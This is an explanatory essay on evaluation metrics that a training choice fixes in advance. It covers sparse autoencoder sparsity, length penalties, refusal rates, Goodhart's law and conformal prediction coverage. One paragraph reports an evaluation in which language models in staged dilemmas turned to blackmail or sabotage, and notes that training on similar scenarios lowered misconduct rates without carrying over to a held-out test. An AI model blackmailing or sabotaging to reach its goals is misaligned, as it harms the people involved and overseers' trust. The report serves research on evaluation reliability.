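# When a training method fixes the quantity used to evaluate it

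## How a training choice can fix a metric in advance

An evaluation metric is a number that researchers compute from a trained model to compare it with other models. Sometimes the training method fixes this number in advance, as it does for some sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers measure its sparsity by L0, the number of directions it uses on an input. In one common design, the developer chooses this number, k, before training. Two SAEs with k = 32 both have an L0 of 32, so comparing their L0 values doesn't help researchers decide which is better.

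*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) compares three SAEs of this design on the activity of image models, and its results have no L0 column. One SAE was the standard version, and the other two had an extra penalty during training. On one image classifier, their explained variance (the share of the variation in the activity that the SAE reproduces) was 0.776, 0.780 and 0.800. Their monosemanticity scores, which measure how alike the images are that activate the same dictionary entry, were 0.346, 0.474 and 0.414. The third SAE had the best reconstruction, but the second had the most coherent entries. L0 could not have shown this difference, because k was 32 for all three. On CLIP, another image model, explained variance was nearly the same for all three (0.775, 0.774 and 0.777), although the architecture does not fix it.

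A metric is *forced* if a training choice determines its value completely or almost completely, and *free* if its value can still vary between methods that make that choice. A metric *discriminates* between methods when they differ on it by more than its noise. Among methods that share the training choice, a forced metric cannot discriminate, but a free one might.

### Setting the sparsity of an autoencoder

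When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activation vector x. A single number in the list often responds to many unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. An SAE is meant to separate these features. Its encoder turns x into a much longer vector z, whose entries are called latents. Its decoder multiplies each active latent by that latent's own direction and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Researchers hope that if only a few latents are active at once, each will stand for one concept a person can recognise.

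Training reduces the reconstruction error, but something must also keep z sparse. The older method adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The second term is the sum of the latents' sizes, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the developer picks. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active, but the developer has to train the SAE and count the active latents to find L0. This L1 penalty also shrinks every latent towards zero, including those that should be large. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) avoids the shrinkage with JumpReLU, an activation function that sets each latent to zero when it falls below that latent's learned threshold. The paper's penalty counts the active latents, so L0 is part of the loss, but the developer can still only adjust it indirectly, through λ.

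Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) dropped the sparsity penalty in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest latents on every input and zeroes the rest. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) states that "k directly is the L0". An encoder that also zeroes negative values could have fewer than k active latents, but Gao and colleagues found that the k largest are almost always positive for reasonable choices of k.

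*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosens this constraint by applying the budget to the whole batch instead of to each input. For a batch of n inputs, the encoder keeps the n × k largest latents across all of them. This still fixes the average L0 at k during training, but L0 can vary between inputs, and in the paper's experiments it ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection, so the average on new data should be close to k but not exactly k.

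To compare JumpReLU with the other two, Bussmann and colleagues had to search for suitable coefficients. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, they used 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 to match 16, 32 and 64 active latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, automates this search with a tuner that adjusts the coefficient during training to reach a target L0. Such a tuner effectively fixes L0 for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs too. Whether a metric is fixed in advance therefore depends on the whole training procedure, not just the activation function.

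### Preference training and refusal training

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards the answers that people, or a model used in their place, prefer. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to give the preferred answer the higher score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one loss for this purpose, max(0, m − (r_w − r_l)), which stays above zero until the preferred answer's score r_w exceeds the rejected answer's score r_l by a margin m. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers often evaluate the resulting model by its win rate, which is how often a judge prefers its answer to a fixed rival's. The measure can also be the training target, as in *SERL* (2025), where the reward is a win rate among candidate answers.

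Reward models tend to give long answers higher scores whatever their quality, so a language model trained with them learns to write long answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the common remedy, a length penalty, in which the developer replaces the reward R with R − λℓ, where ℓ is the answer's length and λ again sets the strength. Long output can have other causes. In the preference training of Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), most of the growth in length came from the model's reasoning trace, which was not shown to the judge, and the developers penalised length there as well.

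Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Developers collect harmful prompts, pair each with a refusal, and train the model to imitate those refusals. They can also reward refusals during preference training. The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that the model declines to answer, which requires evaluators to decide what counts as declining. A simple test searches each answer for phrases from a list, such as "I can't help with that". Having a person or a second model read the whole answer takes more work.

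### Four degrees of forcing

Training methods can constrain a metric more or less tightly. TopK limits L0 to at most k by construction, whatever the dataset, random seed or learning rate. Even an untrained SAE with random weights would normally have an L0 of 32 when k is 32.

A penalty can shift a metric without fixing its value. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell with every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. At the strongest setting, the mean answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on free-form factual questions, which the penalty did not target, dropped from 0.56 to 0.41. How closely a penalty controls length also depends on the test questions. Li and colleagues tested two existing schemes, one that cuts off long answers and one that penalises correct answers that are long for their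 group. The two models averaged similar lengths on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, at 1,438 and 1,349 tokens, but on the harder AIME 2024 competition problems they averaged 3,419 and 9,544.

Fixed wording constrains a score in a different way from TopK. Suppose a developer writes the same stock refusal into every training example, then tests the model by searching for that phrase. The search finds the phrase because the developer trained the model to use it. The refusal rate can still vary with how well the model recognises harmful prompts, so in this respect fixed wording constrains the score less than TopK does. But the search counts an answer as a refusal only if it contains the stock phrase. A model that declines in other words will score lower for equally safe behaviour, while an answer that opens with the stock sentence and then gives dangerous instructions will pass.

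Training on near-copies of the test fixes a metric least firmly, since it does not guarantee the result. One Anthropic evaluation places a model in staged ethical dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail or sabotage. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant resists the temptation. The first attempt lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts with more explicit ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and using more of these transcripts lowered it to about 1%. But training against the evaluation did not reduce misconduct on a held-out evaluation, one used neither in training nor in choosing the method. This weaker form of fixing is perhaps the hardest to notice, because a low rate of misconduct looks like a fact about the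 model in general.

### Leakage, saturation and Goodhart's law

Test-set leakage happens when test items or their answers get into the training data, usually by accident, so that a model can recall what it should have worked out. Testing on new questions exposes leakage but doesn't change a forced metric. On new inputs, a TopK SAE still keeps 32 latents, and a model trained with a length penalty will still tend to write short answers. Likewise, if new dilemmas followed the old plan, the model would already have practised on that plan. Kutasov and colleagues could rule out leakage of the evaluation into pretraining because the models they used were pretrained before Anthropic published the scenario. The models' low rates came from deliberate training on similar scenarios.

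A test is saturated when every model scores near the ceiling. Gao and colleagues criticise a measure with a similar defect. Researchers replace a language model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, then compare the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros. Zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good. Their largest SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, yet GPT-4 with that reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. A more informative scale or a harder test solves saturation. The L0 of SAEs trained with the same k is a different problem, because a harder test won't spread out the values, and an L0 of 32 is nowhere near a ceiling.

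Goodhart's law describes the most similar problem. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give its usual wording as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply the name to optimising a metric so far that further optimisation does no good or does harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training against it yields longer answers that are no better. The metric still changes and may differ widely between two models, but it no longer tracks quality. L0 under TopK has the opposite problem, because it still counts active latents exactly but no longer varies.

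Correcting a Goodhart problem can fix a metric in advance. For example, if a reward model overvalues length, a developer may add a length penalty, which then forces the length score. Lamparth and colleagues similarly distinguish the over-optimisation of a fixed reward from their own subject, which is what happens when a developer edits the reward to remove a known bias. In the basic case, the developer uses a sample of answers to estimate how strongly the reward depends on length, then subtracts that contribution. On that sample, the edited reward then has exactly zero linear dependence on length, so an audit of the targeted feature "passes by construction". The model can still go wrong on the answers it learns to produce afterwards.

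### What a forced metric is still good for

A metric that training fixes in advance is a good check that the constraint is working. If a TopK SAE with k = 32 has an L0 of 40, there is a bug in the code. If a BatchTopK SAE has an average L0 far from k on new text, the threshold estimated on earlier data probably fits the new text poorly. If a model's outputs are as long after training with a length penalty as they were before, the penalty's coefficient was probably too small.

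Fixing a metric in advance is more useful as a way to hold one quantity equal while researchers compare others. In the results of Jacquier and colleagues for the standard TopK SAE on CLIP, raising k from 32 to 64 and then 128 raised explained variance from 0.775 to 0.824 and then 0.873, but lowered monosemanticity from 0.498 to 0.464 and then 0.424. Anyone who compared two methods at different values of k would therefore mix the effect of the method with the effect of k. Bussmann and colleagues criticize the original JumpReLU evaluation for this problem, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked the SAEs closest to the desired sparsity, and some of those they compared directly still differed considerably in L0. Gao and colleagues could not set an exact L0 for the older designs, so they interpolated between the values they had.

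A fair comparison between SAEs has to account for dictionary size as well as L0. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach. In the extreme, an SAE with infinitely many latents could reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent per input, but its latents would have no structure worth studying.

Choices made after training can also hold a quantity equal. Jacquier and colleagues tried several strengths for each extra penalty. Among those that gave reconstruction no worse than the standard SAE's, they kept the one with the highest monosemanticity on validation data. This rule partly explains why explained variance barely changed on CLIP. Their claim that the penalties improve monosemanticity "at no cost to reconstruction quality" therefore partly reflects a condition they imposed. They did find that some settings meet the condition, and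 that with few exceptions these settings raised the monosemanticity score on separate test images.

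## What a fixed quantity can and cannot tell us

When researchers score several models trained with each of several methods, the scores vary for two reasons. One method may be better than another on average. Models trained with the same method also score differently, because each training run starts from its own random seed and each test uses a limited sample of inputs. With a forced metric, the variation between methods disappears, and sometimes the variation among models trained with the same method does too.

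### Splitting the variance of a score

Let $x_{ms}$ be the score of method $m$ in the run with seed $s$:

$$x_{ms}=\mu+a_m+e_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all methods, $a_m$ is the amount by which method $m$ differs from that average, and $e_{ms}$ is the noise in that run. If the noise does not depend on the method, the variances add up, and the discrimination of the metric is the share that comes from the methods:

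$$D=\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}}$$

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses a ratio of this form, with separate noise terms for the training seed and the training checkpoint.

If a training choice gives every method the same score, every $a_m$ is zero, so $V_{\text{between}}$ and $D$ are zero too. The L0 of a TopK SAE also has zero noise, so the formula gives 0/0. A metric that never varies cannot discriminate between methods, so it makes sense to set $D$ to zero here too.

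Collecting more data doesn't change this. If researchers average each method's score over $S$ seeds and $n$ test items, discrimination becomes

$$D_{S,n}=\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{seed}}/S+V_{\text{item}}/n}$$

where $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the noise from training and $V_{\text{item}}$ the noise from the choice of test items. For a free metric, a larger $n$ raises $D$, though only up to a limit, because more items do nothing about the seeds. For a forced metric the numerator is zero, so $D$ stays at zero for every $S$ and $n$. The lack of variation also defeats statistical correction, since a regression cannot estimate the effect of answer length from answers that are all equally long.

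The limit for free metrics matters in practice. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training noise was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) derives a similar limit for benchmarks judged by a language model. If judges disagree about how good a particular system is, only more judges can average out that disagreement, so with a single judge, reliability has a ceiling that more test items cannot raise.

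*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a related ratio on language-model benchmarks. It defines signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the average score, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, also divided by their average. Using models trained on 25 datasets, it measured how often the ranking of two small models matched the ranking of two larger models trained on the same data. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79.

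Larger benchmarks did not always have a better ratio. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, 16 of the subject tests had a higher ratio than the whole benchmark. Changing the metric often helped more. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, Heineman and colleagues replaced the pass rate with a measure of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8.

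### A worked example

This table uses invented numbers for four variants of a BatchTopK SAE, each with k = 32 and trained from three seeds. The "forced" column shows the average L0 on training batches. The "nearly forced" column shows the average L0 on new text, where a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection. The "free" column shows a small classifier's accuracy at recognising concepts from a few latents.

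| Method | L0 in training (forced) | L0 on new text (nearly forced) | Classifier accuracy, % (free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32, 32, 32 | 32.4, 31.8, 32.1 | 71, 73, 72 |
| 2 | 32, 32, 32 | 31.7, 32.3, 32.0 | 77, 75, 76 |
| 3 | 32, 32, 32 | 31.9, 31.6, 32.2 | 79, 78, 80 |
| 4 | 32, 32, 32 | 32.0, 32.3, 31.7 | 73, 74, 72 |
| Variance of the method averages | 0 | 0.0067 | 10 |
| Variance within a method | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
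| Discrimination | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

In the free column the method averages are 72, 76, 79 and 73, and their variance is 10. Averages of three runs would differ a little even if the methods were identical, and this noise is expected to contribute a third of the variance within a method, or 0.33. Subtracting it leaves 9.67 between methods, so the share of the total variance that lies between methods is 9.67/(9.67 + 1), or 0.91.

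In the nearly forced column, noise alone would give the averages a variance of 0.03, more than the 0.0067 in the table. The estimate of $V_{\text{between}}$ is therefore negative, and the usual practice is to set it to zero. If the noise variance were not subtracted, $D$ would be 0.07, which might look like a weak signal.

Chanin handles this problem by simulation instead. With four variants, three seeds and nine saved models per run, pure noise gave an uncorrected ratio above 0.05 in about 21% of trials, above 0.10 in about 2%, and above 0.20 in fewer than 0.1%. Chanin therefore accepts only ratios above 0.20 as reliable evidence. That cut-off applies only to that design. With one score per run, as in the table, pure noise would typically give an uncorrected ratio of around 0.25.

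A metric with a high $D$ can still fail to separate some pairs of methods. Anand's formula for the smallest detectable difference is 1.96 times the square root of twice the error variance. In the free column, the error variance of a three-run average is 1/3, so the smallest detectable difference is about 1.6 points. Three seeds therefore can't separate methods 1 and 4, which differ by one point. Every other pair differs by at least three points.

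With hundreds of seeds, the nearly forced column might also start to discriminate between variants, because one might really average 32.05 active latents on new text and another 31.95. That difference would reflect how well each threshold fits the new text and would be little evidence of whether the latents match concepts. Discrimination is necessary for a useful metric but not sufficient. As Chanin points out, "an arbitrary, repeatable function of SAE latents" could be both stable and discriminating.

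### When training minimises the compared quantity

Researchers who match SAEs on L0 usually go on to compare their reconstruction error, which is a free metric. But it is also the quantity that SAE training minimises. Let $L(\theta)$ be the error of an SAE $\theta$, and let $L^*_k$ be the lowest error that any SAE of the same design can reach with $k$ active latents. If method $m$ produces the SAE $\theta_m$, then

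$$L(\theta_m)=L^*_k+g_m$$

where $g_m$, which cannot be negative, is how far training stopped from the minimum. $L^*_k$ is the same for every method, so any difference in error between two methods is a difference in $g$. The comparison ranks them as optimisers.

The image-model results of Jacquier and colleagues may be an example. On one classifier, the error fell with an extra penalty, even though the penalty gave training a second goal besides low error. Unless the penalty mainly helped on unseen images, the standard training must have stopped well short of the lowest error available to it. This result is useful, but it is about the training procedure. When the designs differ too, as with TopK and JumpReLU, $L^*_k$ can also differ, so the comparison reflects both optimisation and the flexibility of the design.

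Lower error means higher quality only under a further condition. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the solution that the researchers actually want, such as an SAE whose latents match the model's real features, and let $c(\theta)$ be the quantity they hold fixed at $k$. A matched comparison on $L$ points towards $\theta^\circ$ only if

$$c(\theta^\circ)=k \quad\text{and}\quad L(\theta^\circ)\le L(\theta)\ \text{ for every } \theta \text{ with } c(\theta)=k$$

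The condition requires that the right solution satisfy the constraint and that no other solution satisfying it score better. If either part is false, a better optimiser will eventually move away from the right solution, as can happen to an SAE when k is smaller than the number of features present in the data. Even when both parts are true, the condition covers only the end point of optimisation. To rank methods that fall short of it, researchers also need lower $L$ to correspond to higher quality among the imperfect solutions those methods produce.

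Forecasting has a version of this requirement. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 and the forecaster reports $q$. Under squared error the expected penalty is $0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2$, which is lowest at $q=0.7$. Under absolute error it is $0.7(1-q)+0.3q$, which is lowest at $q=1$. Both rules distinguish between forecasters, but a competition using absolute error would reward people for exaggerating their confidence.

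### Tests with the same false-alarm rate

Statisticians have long fixed one quantity so that they can compare tests on another. A hypothesis test has a false-alarm rate, the probability that it reports an effect when there is none, and a power, the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Power means little on its own, because a test that always reports an effect has a power of 100%. Researchers therefore set the false-alarm rate first, often at 5%, and prefer the test with the most power at that rate.

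Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 which test has the most power for a given false-positive rate when both hypotheses are fully specified. That test reports an effect whenever the data are sufficiently more probable if there is an effect than if there is none. The condition for a valid comparison clearly holds here, because researchers want power itself and not a proxy for it. When the size or kind of effect is unknown, there may be no single best test, because the best test for one kind of effect may have little power to detect another.

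*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their overall scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and first averaging over repeated answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. All three analyses have the same false-alarm rate, so that rate cannot be used to choose among them.

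A test based on a forced metric has power equal to its false-alarm rate, because the score has the same distribution whether or not the methods differ in quality. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a related result about benchmarks. They place every question on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1 and find the widest gap that contains no questions. If a model improves only on a band of difficulty no wider than that gap, then in the worst case the power to detect the improvement equals the false-alarm rate, however many times the model answers each question. Adding questions inside the gap would solve this problem, but more questions would not help with a forced metric.

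### Prediction sets with the same coverage

Conformal prediction is a closer parallel to the TopK SAE. It makes a classifier output a set of labels instead of one, and it guarantees how often the set contains the right label. The developer chooses an error rate $\alpha$, say 10%. On labelled examples held out from training, a score measures how badly each true label fits the classifier's output. The developer picks a threshold that about 90% of these scores fall below. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is below the threshold.

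If the new inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples, the set will contain the right label at least 90% of the time. This frequency is called coverage, and the guarantee holds even for a useless classifier, though its sets will be very large. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, concludes that coverage "need not be reported as an evaluation metric", since only chance or a faulty implementation could make it miss its target. Average set size should be reported, and smaller sets are better.

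Calibration nearly fixes coverage, and the size of the remaining variation is known from theory. According to Boman, the true coverage of one calibrated predictor follows a beta distribution. With 999 labelled examples and an error rate of 10%, the mean coverage is 90% and the standard deviation is just under one percentage point. A larger test set would measure that predictor's coverage more precisely, but the deviation from 90% would still come from which examples happened to be in the calibration sample.

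However, Boman's advice is a little too confident. In the audit of conformal prediction software in *pyconformal* (2026), the default versions of two common methods in the MAPIE library covered 97.5% and 96.9% with a 90% target and ten classes. Their sets were about 20% larger than those of the randomized versions. The audit classes these defaults as choices, not errors, so neither of Boman's two explanations applies. Anyone who compared set sizes without checking coverage would wrongly attribute the difference to the scoring method instead of the software setting.

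### When a matched comparison misleads

*Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2016) gives the best argument for matching methods on coverage. It considers an ideal case in which the developer knows the true probability of every label for every input. Ranking labels by these probabilities then gives the smallest average set at every level of coverage, which the paper proves with the Neyman-Pearson lemma. A researcher could match methods at any coverage, compare average set size, and be sure that no method would produce smaller sets than the true probabilities. Without matching, the comparison would be almost worthless, because any method can shrink its sets by including the true label less often.

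The guarantee depends on how researchers measure size. Another common criterion is the share of sets that contain more than one label, and Vovk and colleagues show with a small example that it can favour the wrong method. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the error rate is 20%. A method that ranks labels by their true probabilities always outputs the two likeliest. A rival method wrongly treats the two less likely labels as equal, and outputs all three labels 60% of the time and only the likeliest one 40% of the time. Both methods have 80% coverage. The rival produces fewer sets with more than one label (60% against 100%), but its sets are larger on average (2.2 labels against 2). Vovk and colleagues compare such criteria to improper scoring rules.

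Even when researchers match models on a sound criterion, which model does better can depend on the level at which they match them. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) compares two language models trained on mathematics problems, one in the ordinary way and the other for use with 64 attempts per problem. With one attempt per problem, the ordinary model solved 15.8% of the problems and the other solved 13.5%. With 64 attempts, the ordinary model solved 59.8% at least once and the other solved 67.6%. The model trained for 64 attempts overtook the ordinary one between four and eight attempts. The standard errors are about two points, so the gain at 64 attempts is much better established than the loss at one. A study that compared the models only at one attempt would have missed the main benefit of the new method.

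One remedy is to compare methods across a range of levels. Boman averages set size over error rates from near zero up to the classifier's own error rate. This avoids choosing one level arbitrarily, but the average can hide a crossing like the one Ousherovitch and Tewari found.

A harder problem arises when the fixed quantity is an average that hides what people care about. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) studied photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of them rare in the data. At 90% coverage, the standard method had the smallest prediction sets, with 1.57 species on average. But for 421 species, the set contained the right answer less than half the time. The method reached 90% overall because it did well on common plants. Calibrating each species separately left no species below half, but the average set then contained 780 species.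 A method that adjusts for how common each species is reduced the number below half from 421 to 180, with an average of 2.57 species per set.

Ding and colleagues also show that the best method depends on which quantity is held fixed. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability of species $y$ given photograph $x$, and $p(y)$ the overall frequency of that species. To get the smallest sets at a given overall coverage, a method should include the species with the highest $p(y\mid x)$. If the target is instead coverage averaged equally over species, it should include those with the highest $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$. Each rule gives the smallest sets when methods are matched on its own target, so researchers have to choose the target before they compare set sizes. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) found a similar conflict in predicting numbers. A method called C-PCP was among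 the best at keeping its coverage steady across different kinds of input, but it also produced some of the largest prediction intervals, so a comparison of size at equal overall coverage would have ranked it near the bottom.

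## Sparse autoencoders tested on data with known features

To compare reconstruction error without relying on a single value of k, researchers train each design at several values and plot error against L0. They prefer the design with the lower curve because it has less error at the same sparsity. In Gao and colleagues' plot, where every SAE had 32,768 latents, the TopK curve was below the curves of two other designs and close to that of a third.

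Gao and colleagues warned that their end goal was to find useful features, not to lower the curve. The plot helps with that goal only if SAEs with less error also have latents closer to the model's real features. Nobody can check this directly on a language model, because nobody knows what its real features are, but researchers can check it on synthetic data. They choose a set of feature directions, randomly pick which ones are active on each input, and add up the active ones. They train the SAE on only the sums, then compare its latents with the directions they chose.

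### Setting L0 too low

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) began with five orthogonal features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so inputs had two active features on average. They call this average the true L0 of the data. Feature A had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, B to E, which were uncorrelated with one another.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained another with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK's batch-wide budget allows. They started it from the correct directions so that any errors would come from the training objective rather than a bad starting point. Training still moved the SAE away from those directions. The latents for B to E each picked up some of A, but none of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, they picked up a negative amount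 of A, and when it was zero, they picked up none. With an L0 below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

In a language model, a latent for French poetry might then include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature, only because the two rarely occur together.

The second data set had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 11, the SAE again learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features.

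Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the correct directions, limited it to five active latents, and compared it with the trained one on 100,000 inputs. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, and the hand-built SAE 4.88. A researcher who used the plot to choose between them would therefore reject the correct one. The hand-built SAE also had more error at the other L0 values below 11. Even at an L0 of 1, the trained SAE had less error, although its latents bore little resemblance to the real features.

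An L0 that is too low early in training can also cause lasting errors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started L0 at 20 and lowered it to 11 during training, the SAE still found the right features. But when they started it at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

### Why mixing features lowers the error

The paper's proof illustrates the reason with two features, A and B, each with strength 1 when active, and an SAE that can use only one latent per input. A appears alone on 40% of inputs, A and B appear together on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. If a latent points exactly along A, the squared error is 0 when A appears alone and 1 when both appear, because the SAE misses B. The average squared error over all inputs is therefore 0.4.

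If that latent is tilted to contain A and B in a ratio of 6 to 4, the error on inputs with A alone rises to 0.31, but the error on inputs with both falls to 0.08. The average drops to 0.15. If one latent instead pointed along A and the other along the sum of A and B, the SAE would reconstruct every input perfectly using only one latent at a time, but no latent would represent B by itself.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this effect. The first shows that if two features sometimes occur together and an SAE can use only one latent at a time, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes the features. The second covers any number of features and any k, the number of latents the SAE can use at a time. If some inputs contain more than k active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so some small change to it lowers the error and makes the latents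 worse.

The proof tilts latent $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$. On inputs where latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present but left out, the tilt recovers a little of $j$, and the error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On other inputs, the tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller. At $\varepsilon=0$ the slope of the expected error is

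$$-2\,P\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$$

where $P$ is the probability that feature $j$ is left out in this way, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features on those inputs. Strengths are positive, so the slope is negative whenever $P$ is above zero.

The theorem predicts that a latent will tilt towards any omitted feature that occurs alongside its own, but the trained latents did not mix uncorrelated features, and they tilted away from negatively correlated ones. The likely reason for the mismatch is that the proof assumes an SAE without biases. A decoder bias adds the same vector to every reconstruction, so it can supply the average amount of a missing feature. A latent can then lower the error further by tilting only if the missing feature is more or less likely than usual when the latent is active, which means the two are correlated.

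In either case, the matched comparison fails because the correct dictionary needs 11 active latents on an average input, but only five are allowed.

### Setting L0 too high

Error can also be misleading when L0 is too high. The toy network in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* has eight dimensions for 32 features and represents 22 of them. On average, only about one of these 22 is active per input. The study trained SAEs with 128 latents on this network and counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.90).

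| SAE | L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1 penalty, strong | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1 penalty, weak | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

Raising k from 4 to 13 cut TopK's error by a factor of 34, while feature recovery collapsed. These two SAEs have different L0 values, but the plot is also misleading for comparing designs at the higher L0. TopK has about a tenth of the L1 design's error there, yet the two recover about equally few features. At an L0 of about 4, TopK has lower error and better recovery, so the plot happens to rank the two designs correctly.

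### Looking for the right L0

If researchers knew the true L0 of a language model, they could set k to that value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to look for it. When many latents contain a little of the same feature, they point in more similar directions. The proposed measure is the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|$$

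Here $h$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If the real features are at right angles, the correct dictionary scores zero, and mixing a shared feature into two or more latents raises the score above zero. On the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum was still near 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so that they had to overlap.

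They then trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, and compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing, in which a simple classifier predicts a labelled concept from a few latents. The benchmark had more than 100 such tasks. In layer 5, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing was best near the same point. Above 200, the curve was almost flat, and its lowest point lay somewhere in the flat part. The best probing results therefore matched the bend in the curve, which takes some judgement to locate. On Llama-3.2-1b, a small model from Meta, the curve had a clear minimum.

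Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using the measure to rule out values that are clearly too low, not to find an exact optimum. Even this use would affect a lot of existing work, because they estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is between 200 and 250, and most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. Gao and colleagues had already seen a related pattern on GPT-2 Small, where single latents first got better and then worse at detecting known concepts as k increased.

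There may also be no single correct L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. In Gemma-2-2b, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

The decoder measure is informative only if training doesn't optimise it directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$, which worked on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. An SAE trained this way would have a low $c_{\text{dec}}$ partly because training minimised it, so researchers would have to evaluate the SAE another way, such as by probing.

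In the JumpReLU experiments on the 50-feature data, a wide range of sparsity coefficients all gave an L0 close to 11. L0 could vary within limits during training, so this result provided information about the data. TopK would have hidden that information because the developer sets L0 in advance.

### The right L0 without the right features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, who also compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on real models, found that the correct L0 is not enough. They packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions and made each feature active with probability 0.00625, so that an input contained 20 on average. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its size and sparsity both matched the data. For each feature $f_i$, they measured the similarity of the closest latent:

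$$\text{Recovery}(f_i)=\max_j \cos(f_i,d_j)$$

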